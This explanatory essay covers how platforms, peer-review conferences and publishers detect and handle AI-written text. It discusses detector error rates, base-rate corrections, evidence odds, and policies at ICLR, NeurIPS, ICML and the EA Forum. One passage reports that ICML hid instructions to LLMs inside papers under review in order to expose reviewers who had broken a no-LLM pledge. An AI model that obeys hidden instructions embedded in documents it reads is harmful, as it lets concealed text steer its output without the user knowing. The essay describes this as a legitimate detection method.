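YouTube gets more than 20 million uploads a day and can't check every video either, so it samples selectively rather than at random. Reviewers may concentrate on a channel's most viewed and newest videos and on those with the most watch time. This finds the material that reaches the most people, but a channel could hide bad videos among its less popular ones.

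Escalating penalties make it safer to act on a quick check. Suppose reviewers wrongly find a fault in 1% of honest posts. If the errors are independent, an honest user with five checked posts has about a 5% chance of at least one wrong finding but only about a 0.1% chance of at least two. A platform could therefore warn users for the first fault and suspend them for the second. The errors won't be independent if reviewers keep misunderstanding the same user's dialect or humour, so a second reviewer should look at the case before a suspension.

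Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content also saves reviewers' time. Once editors have established that someone has a history of AI use, they can remove that person's other edits without reviewing each one, provided the edits match the known AI edits in timing and pattern. Anyone may restore the text, but must first check it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

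If someone leaves 50 suspect articles and each takes an hour to check, volunteers no longer have to spend 50 hours checking before they remove them. They can check only the articles they want to keep. But good human writing may be removed too if nobody steps in to save it.

LLMs can also do some of the checking. Suppose that 5% of the 100,000 posts break a rule, and that an LLM catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 9,250 posts. Checking only those would take about 96 full-time reviewers, while checking every post would take more than 1,000. But 4,750 of the flags would be wrong, so removing flagged posts automatically would delete more good posts than bad ones. The LLM would also miss 500 bad posts.

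Base rates limit LLM reviewers just as they limit AI-text detectors, but a person can often check the fault an LLM reports. If it reports that a cited paper doesn't exist, a person can look for the paper. Some checks don't need an LLM. An ordinary program can search a database for every reference, and a person can then look for the few it can't find, such as obscure books.

LLM review is least reliable on specialist topics, where expert review is also most expensive. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a specialist question correctly may also miss the errors in someone else's answer.

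### When authorship is what matters

An LLM could write a moving account of surviving cancer in which every medical fact is correct. The account would pass any test of accuracy or style and still deceive a reader who took comfort from it. Good writing also can't show that a restaurant reviewer ate the meal, that an expert examined a paper, or that a prize-winning author wrote the story. As models improve, quality tests will catch fewer of these deceptions.

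A hotel site can require a booking record from reviewers and then let them use a chatbot to write about their stay. In the US, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 prohibits businesses from creating or selling reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product. The rule applies whether a person or a model wrote the fake review. YouTube could also rewrite its ban on paying AI "doctors" as a ban on false claims of expertise, which would cover human impostors too.

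A fiction prize has no equivalent of a booking record, and its judges reward the author's own skill. If an AI-written story wins, a writer who did their own work loses the prize, even if readers enjoy the winning story. In peer review, an editor who wanted a chatbot's opinion could have asked one directly. Prize organisers and editors need a rule about AI use and a way to enforce it.

One way is to make participants state what help they used and penalise those who lie. Reviewers for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, worked under either a policy that allowed some LLM use or one that banned it. The organisers hid instructions to LLMs in the papers under review and found that some reviewers under the ban had used an LLM anyway. ICML rejected nearly 500 papers by those reviewers. Since other reviewers were allowed to use LLMs, the penalty was for breaking an agreement.

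### Making honesty worthwhile

People will hide their AI use if they are penalised too heavily for admitting it. From May 2025, curl asked everyone who reported a security flaw whether they had used AI, and Stenberg said those who answered yes could expect extra questions. Developers of the main Haskell compiler raised the same problem in a mailing list thread titled *Truthfully discloses LLM generation => Additional scrutiny or stricter review*. If only people who admit to using an LLM get a stricter review, they are penalised for being honest. One developer replied that reviewers need to know where ideas came from and how much effort went into the code, and called withholding this "simply poor collaboration".

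Suppose that disclosing AI use cuts a paper's chance of acceptance from 30% to 20%, and that an author caught lying about it loses the equivalent of two accepted papers. An author who discloses then loses 0.1 of an accepted paper on average, so lying leaves the author better off if the chance of getting caught is below 5% (0.1 / 2).

A conference could discourage lying about AI use by increasing the penalty, but this would also increase the harm from a false accusation. It could instead give people less reason to lie by holding disclosed AI work to the same standard as other submissions. A fiction prize that bans AI can't do that, because an entrant who admits to using it is disqualified.

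Penalties for lying also require proof. Leftover chatbot phrases, hidden instructions and an author's admission can sometimes provide it, but a careful liar may leave no trace. The 2025 study of American newspapers found that they rarely disclosed AI use, so a platform shouldn't expect people to volunteer it.

The wording of the question matters too. One proposal on the IETF list had two checkboxes, one asking whether the authors used AI to produce the draft and the other whether they had personally verified the AI-generated material. The second is more useful to a reader relying on the document. "Did you use AI?" could cover anything from a spelling correction to a complete draft, so an honest person might answer it wrongly. A prize that will disqualify people for lying should ask something narrower, such as whether a model wrote any complete sentences in the story.

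## If a platform does use a classifier, what should its score decide?

A platform can use a detector's score to estimate how much AI text is on the whole site, choose which posts moderators read first, or decide whether to ask an author a question, label a post, remove it, or ban its author. Mistakes do more harm at each step. A wrong flag in a review queue wastes a few minutes of a moderator's time, but someone who is wrongly banned loses their account and perhaps their reputation, so a detector can be good enough for the earlier uses and not for the later ones.

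### Estimates for a whole site

An estimate for a whole site can be accurate even when many single flags are wrong, because the platform can subtract errors that happen at a known rate. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), which estimates how many arXiv papers LLMs wrote, uses a standard correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

share of AI text = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

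If a platform gets 100,000 posts a day, 5% of them AI-written, and its detector catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, the detector will flag 5,700 posts a day, or 5.7%. The formula estimates the AI-written share as (0.057 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01 − 0.05), which is exactly 5%. But one in six flagged posts is still human-written, and the formula can't be used to identify which ones.

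The accuracy of the correction depends on the error rates used in it. The arXiv study measured false positives on papers from 2020–22 and assumed that its detectors missed no AI-written text. On the platform above, that assumption would lower the estimate only slightly, to 4.7%, but a wrong false positive rate can distort the estimate much more.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, faced this problem with 5.1 million web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive. They set their detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of the human text in benchmark collections. They ran their main detector, an open version of Pangram, on pages saved before 2022, where almost every flag had to be a mistake. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The wrong flags clustered on particular sites, which suggests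 that page templates triggered them.

If the platform's true false positive rate were 4.5% and it corrected for a rate of only 1%, it would estimate its AI share at 8.5% instead of the correct 5%. It should therefore measure the rate on its own old posts, separately for each group it wants to compare. After making such corrections, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by an LLM.

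Patrick Traynor began to doubt detectors after press reports that AI was writing more and more of the scientific literature made him wonder, "How do they know?" (University of Florida, 2026). The raw share of papers a detector flags is a poor estimate of AI use, but correcting it for the detector's errors makes it much better, if the researchers measured those errors on the same kind of text.

How staff prepare a text for scoring can also change its label without much changing the overall estimate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* removed headers, essay prompts and stray formatting from college applications before scoring them. This changed the label on 1,015 essays, or 2.7%, and 865 of those went from AI to not AI. The estimate for all applicants moved by a few percentage points at most, but an admissions officer who skipped the cleaning would have suspected the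 writers of those 865 essays.

### Adding a second piece of evidence

A moderator can also use the estimate for the site as the starting odds for a single post. If 5% of posts are AI-written, the odds that a given post is AI-written start at 1 to 19, and a flag from the detector above raises them to 5 to 1, or 83%. If the moderator then finds an independent sign that is five times as common in AI text as in human text, such as few saved drafts, the odds rise to 25 to 1, or 96%.

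Whether those odds justify acting depends on how much more harm a wrong action does than leaving AI text alone. If wrongly removing a post does 20 times as much harm as leaving up an AI-written one, removal does more good than harm only when the odds are above 20 to 1. The ratios in this table are invented, and a platform would have to choose its own.

| Use of the score | Harm of a wrong action, relative to missing one AI text | Odds needed | One flag (5 to 1) | Flag and independent sign (25 to 1) |
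|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the post in a review queue | 0.1 | 1 to 10 | Enough | Enough |
| Ask the author a question | 1 | 1 to 1 | Enough | Enough |
| Label the post | 10 | 10 to 1 | Not enough | Enough |
| Remove the post | 20 | 20 to 1 | Not enough | Enough |
| Ban the author | 200 | 200 to 1 | Not enough | Not enough |

If only 0.5% of posts are AI-written, the same flag and the same sign give odds of about 2.4 to 1, which wouldn't justify even a label.

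The calculation fails when the two signs are linked. Suppose every AI post and 20% of human posts leave few drafts. Then all 4,750 flagged AI posts have few drafts. If the signs are independent, so do 190 of the 950 flagged human posts, and the odds that a flagged post with few drafts is AI-written are 25 to 1. But some people write in a word processor, run a grammar checker and paste in the result. The polished prose may trigger the detector, and the pasting leaves few drafts. If every wrongly flagged post came from someone with this habit, all 950 would have few drafts, and the odds would stay at 5 to 1. If 60% of the 950 had few drafts, the odds would rise only to about 8 to 1.

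Some schools tell staff to confirm a flag with a second detector. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) compares this to asking a group of phrenologists for a diagnosis, because the tools share the same flaws. Visokay and colleagues tested whether detectors make the same errors, using 1.77 million English or partly English pages from before 2022. The open Pangram model, a trained classifier, and Binoculars, which measures predictability, both wrongly flagged 5,278 of them. If their errors were independent, both would have flagged about 5,422. So on these pages, a flag from a second, different kind of detector did add evidence, though the result may not carry over to student essays.

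Detectors from the same company can miss many of the same AI texts. On one benchmark, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the open Pangram model had missed, but only 4% of those it had caught. Even the two different kinds of detector tended to miss the same AI texts, so passing both is weaker evidence of human authorship than it would be if their errors were independent.

Looking for signs of AI style is a particularly poor way to check a detector's result. Bassett and colleagues describe staff who see a flag, look for em dashes or the word "delve", and treat whatever they find as confirmation. The detector has probably already counted those features, so the staff are counting them twice.

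Evidence can also lower the odds that a flagged author used AI. If a detailed draft history is ten times as common among honest writers as among people who used AI, producing one lowers those odds from 5:1 to 1:2.

### What machine-learning conferences did

ICLR had to deal with AI-written reviews as well as papers. A scan by Pangram Labs suggested that an LLM had fully written 21% of the conference's 2026 reviews, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, the corrected share would be about 20%, so the scan was good evidence of a widespread problem, though much weaker evidence against any particular reviewer.

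ICLR (2025) used detectors to choose which papers its area chairs, the researchers who oversee groups of papers, should check. It rejected a paper only if the chairs found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. For reviews, ICLR ran two detectors and told area chairs about any review that both rated entirely AI-written. The chairs treated this as one sign of quality among others, as they would an unusually short review, because the organisers didn't want to punish someone who had used an LLM to write up a sound judgment.

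A separate program looked for invented references. It made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked each paper it flagged. Authors could also appeal after a rejection. ICLR's retrospective doesn't give the number of successful appeals, which would help other conferences judge the process.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, relied far more on the scores. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 of the 969 submissions without review and without a normal right of appeal. It asked for proof that another 123 had followed the rule.

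The organisers took several steps to avoid mistakes. Pangram splits a paper into passages and reports the share it rates as AI-written. With the usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of the submissions scored at least 90%. The organisers switched to passages of about 100 words, so that a little AI text wouldn't cause a long passage to be rated as AI-written, and the figure fell to 12.7%. They also applied permitted uses of AI, such as proofreading, to ten human-written passages, and Pangram flagged none.

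As a control, they ran Pangram on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT. None scored 50% or higher. By the rule of three, the false positive rate could still be as high as 1.9%, or about 18 of the 969 submissions. The control also used the longer passages, so it didn't test the exact procedure used to decide the rejections. The true number of mistakes may well be far smaller, but 159 papers are too few to establish that.

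NeurIPS rejected 77 papers based only on a detector score of at least 90%. It rejected 79 more using a lower threshold of 80% because there was another warning sign, such as an author with another rejected paper. That sign isn't independent evidence if the same detector led to the other rejection.

The weakest rule covered 22 papers that scored at least 50% and whose authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared any use. An honest author who didn't use AI would also declare no use. If all such authors did so, and half of the rule-breakers did too, declaring no use would halve the odds of AI use. NeurIPS instead treated it as a reason to lower the threshold. Lying about AI use may deserve a penalty, but the organisers first need other evidence that the author lied.

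NeurIPS opened 123 submissions to appeal and gave their authors less than two weeks. It asked for a version history that marked the paper before AI edits, after AI edits and as submitted, with an analysis showing that AI had added no new substance. Someone who never used AI has no "after AI" version to mark, although the organisers said they would consider equivalents. The organisers argued that authors should bear the burden of proof, because AI-written papers make reviewers do checks that the authors should have done.

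ICML used the hidden instructions it had placed in papers, rather than general detectors, to decide whom to punish. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that these instructions exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. A person verified every case before ICML rejected any papers. For 2027, ICLR may compare a reviewer's rough first notes with the final review, alongside detector results. The notes would give the organisers evidence beyond how the final review sounds.

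### Forums and publishers

The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, first asked authors to disclose AI writing. Some disclosed help that didn't need disclosing, while others posted AI text and claimed to have substantially edited it. In July 2026 the forum began using Pangram scores to automatically label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written (EA Forum, 2026).

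The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see the label while drafting and dispute it with the moderators. This preview keeps the label from surprising honest authors, but it lets others reword a post until the label disappears. The forum doesn't label comments, which avoids the short texts on which detectors are least accurate.

A public label can still embarrass an innocent author, so a platform needs better evidence to label a post than to put it in a private queue. But readers can ignore the label and judge the post for themselves. LessWrong, a related forum, is stricter. Authors there must put AI-written text in marked sections, and the site automatically rejects posts whose unmarked text scores above a threshold.

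Book publishers have more to lose from a mistake. They have added AI clauses to contracts and use Pangram to vet manuscripts, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by The Week. But the best-known withdrawal began with readers analysing the text, not with a detector. Hachette pulled the book, Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl*, after the New York Times took up the case, according to the publishing commentator Jane Friedman.

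For *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026), the Authors Guild ran ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier through five detectors. Pangram rated all ten as 0% AI-written, and Originality.ai never went above 1%. ZeroGPT's ratings ranged from 5% to 76%, and Sidekicker.ai rated every article at least 71% AI-written. Ten articles are too few to show that Pangram is safe, but they are enough to rule out Sidekicker.ai. The Guild says a publisher would breach a contract by canceling it because of a score alone.

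### Should a score count against a person at all?

Bassett and colleagues want schools to stop using detectors. They argue that a doctor can usually confirm a medical test result another way, whereas nobody can confirm who wrote a flagged essay. Even a confession isn't proof, because a frightened student may admit to something they didn't do. They also say that detector scores don't meet the usual standard of proof in misconduct cases, the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

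The odds calculation partly supports them, because the probability that a flagged text is AI-written depends on the base rate. A panel that knows neither the base rate nor the error rate for similar students can't tell whether the flag meets the standard. This is a strong argument against convicting someone on a score, but a weaker one against using scores to decide what to read first.

Deferring to the score is a problem even when moderators review every flagged post. If 83% of flags are correct, a moderator who agrees with every flag will be right 83% of the time without reading anything, and managers may not notice. The platform can hide the scores and mix in posts the detector didn't flag, along with old posts the platform knows people wrote. Moderators who keep marking the old posts as AI-written aren't checking properly.

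Defenders of detectors reply that refusing to use them also harms people. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) warns against overreacting to detectors' faults and favours training and responsible use over bans. Readers lose time on posts that, as the EA Forum's moderators describe them, look worth reading but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. Honest writers lose out as well. NPR reports that submissions to the magazine Clarkesworld doubled from about 1,100 a month in 2021, and that in February 2023 it had to stop accepting submissions from anyone for a while.

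Banning detectors also wouldn't end suspicion, as the *Shy Girl* case shows. People would still accuse writers on a hunch, and the error rate of hunches is rarely measured. In Visokay and colleagues' check, Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. An accurate detector could protect some writers from such accusations, as long as moderators don't treat a low score as proof of innocence. Schools can replace detectors with oral exams or supervised writing, but a platform with millions of strangers can't, so it has more reason to use scores for sorting.

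### Safeguards

Bassett and colleagues would reject any use of scores against students. Less absolute critics and most defenders of classifiers have enough common ground for four safeguards.

The platform should set its cap on false positives before it scans anything. NeurIPS chose its thresholds after seeing the scores, which makes it harder to show that it didn't pick them to get a certain number of rejections. The BFI paper recommends a strict cap for schools, partly because it would also avoid flagging students who use light help such as Grammarly.

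Outsiders should audit the detector regularly and publish the results because, as Epoch AI points out, its maker can update it without notice. Garland wants schools to measure false positives separately for common groups of students and kinds of assignment before they use a detector.

Anyone facing a penalty should be able to see the evidence and respond to it. Someone other than the original decision-maker should hear the appeal and, if the writer keeps no drafts, accept other evidence, such as a conversation about the work. The platform should also publish how many people appealed and how many won. A high success rate would be a clear warning of wrongful penalties, though the figures will miss some mistakes because some innocent people won't appeal.

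Finally, a platform should not penalize anyone on a score alone. ICLR's rule for papers meets this standard, because an invented reference is a fault whatever the detector's score. A second detector score or a list of suspicious words doesn't meet it. In the example above, even if the platform required an independent sign as well as a flag, it would remove 190 human posts a day.
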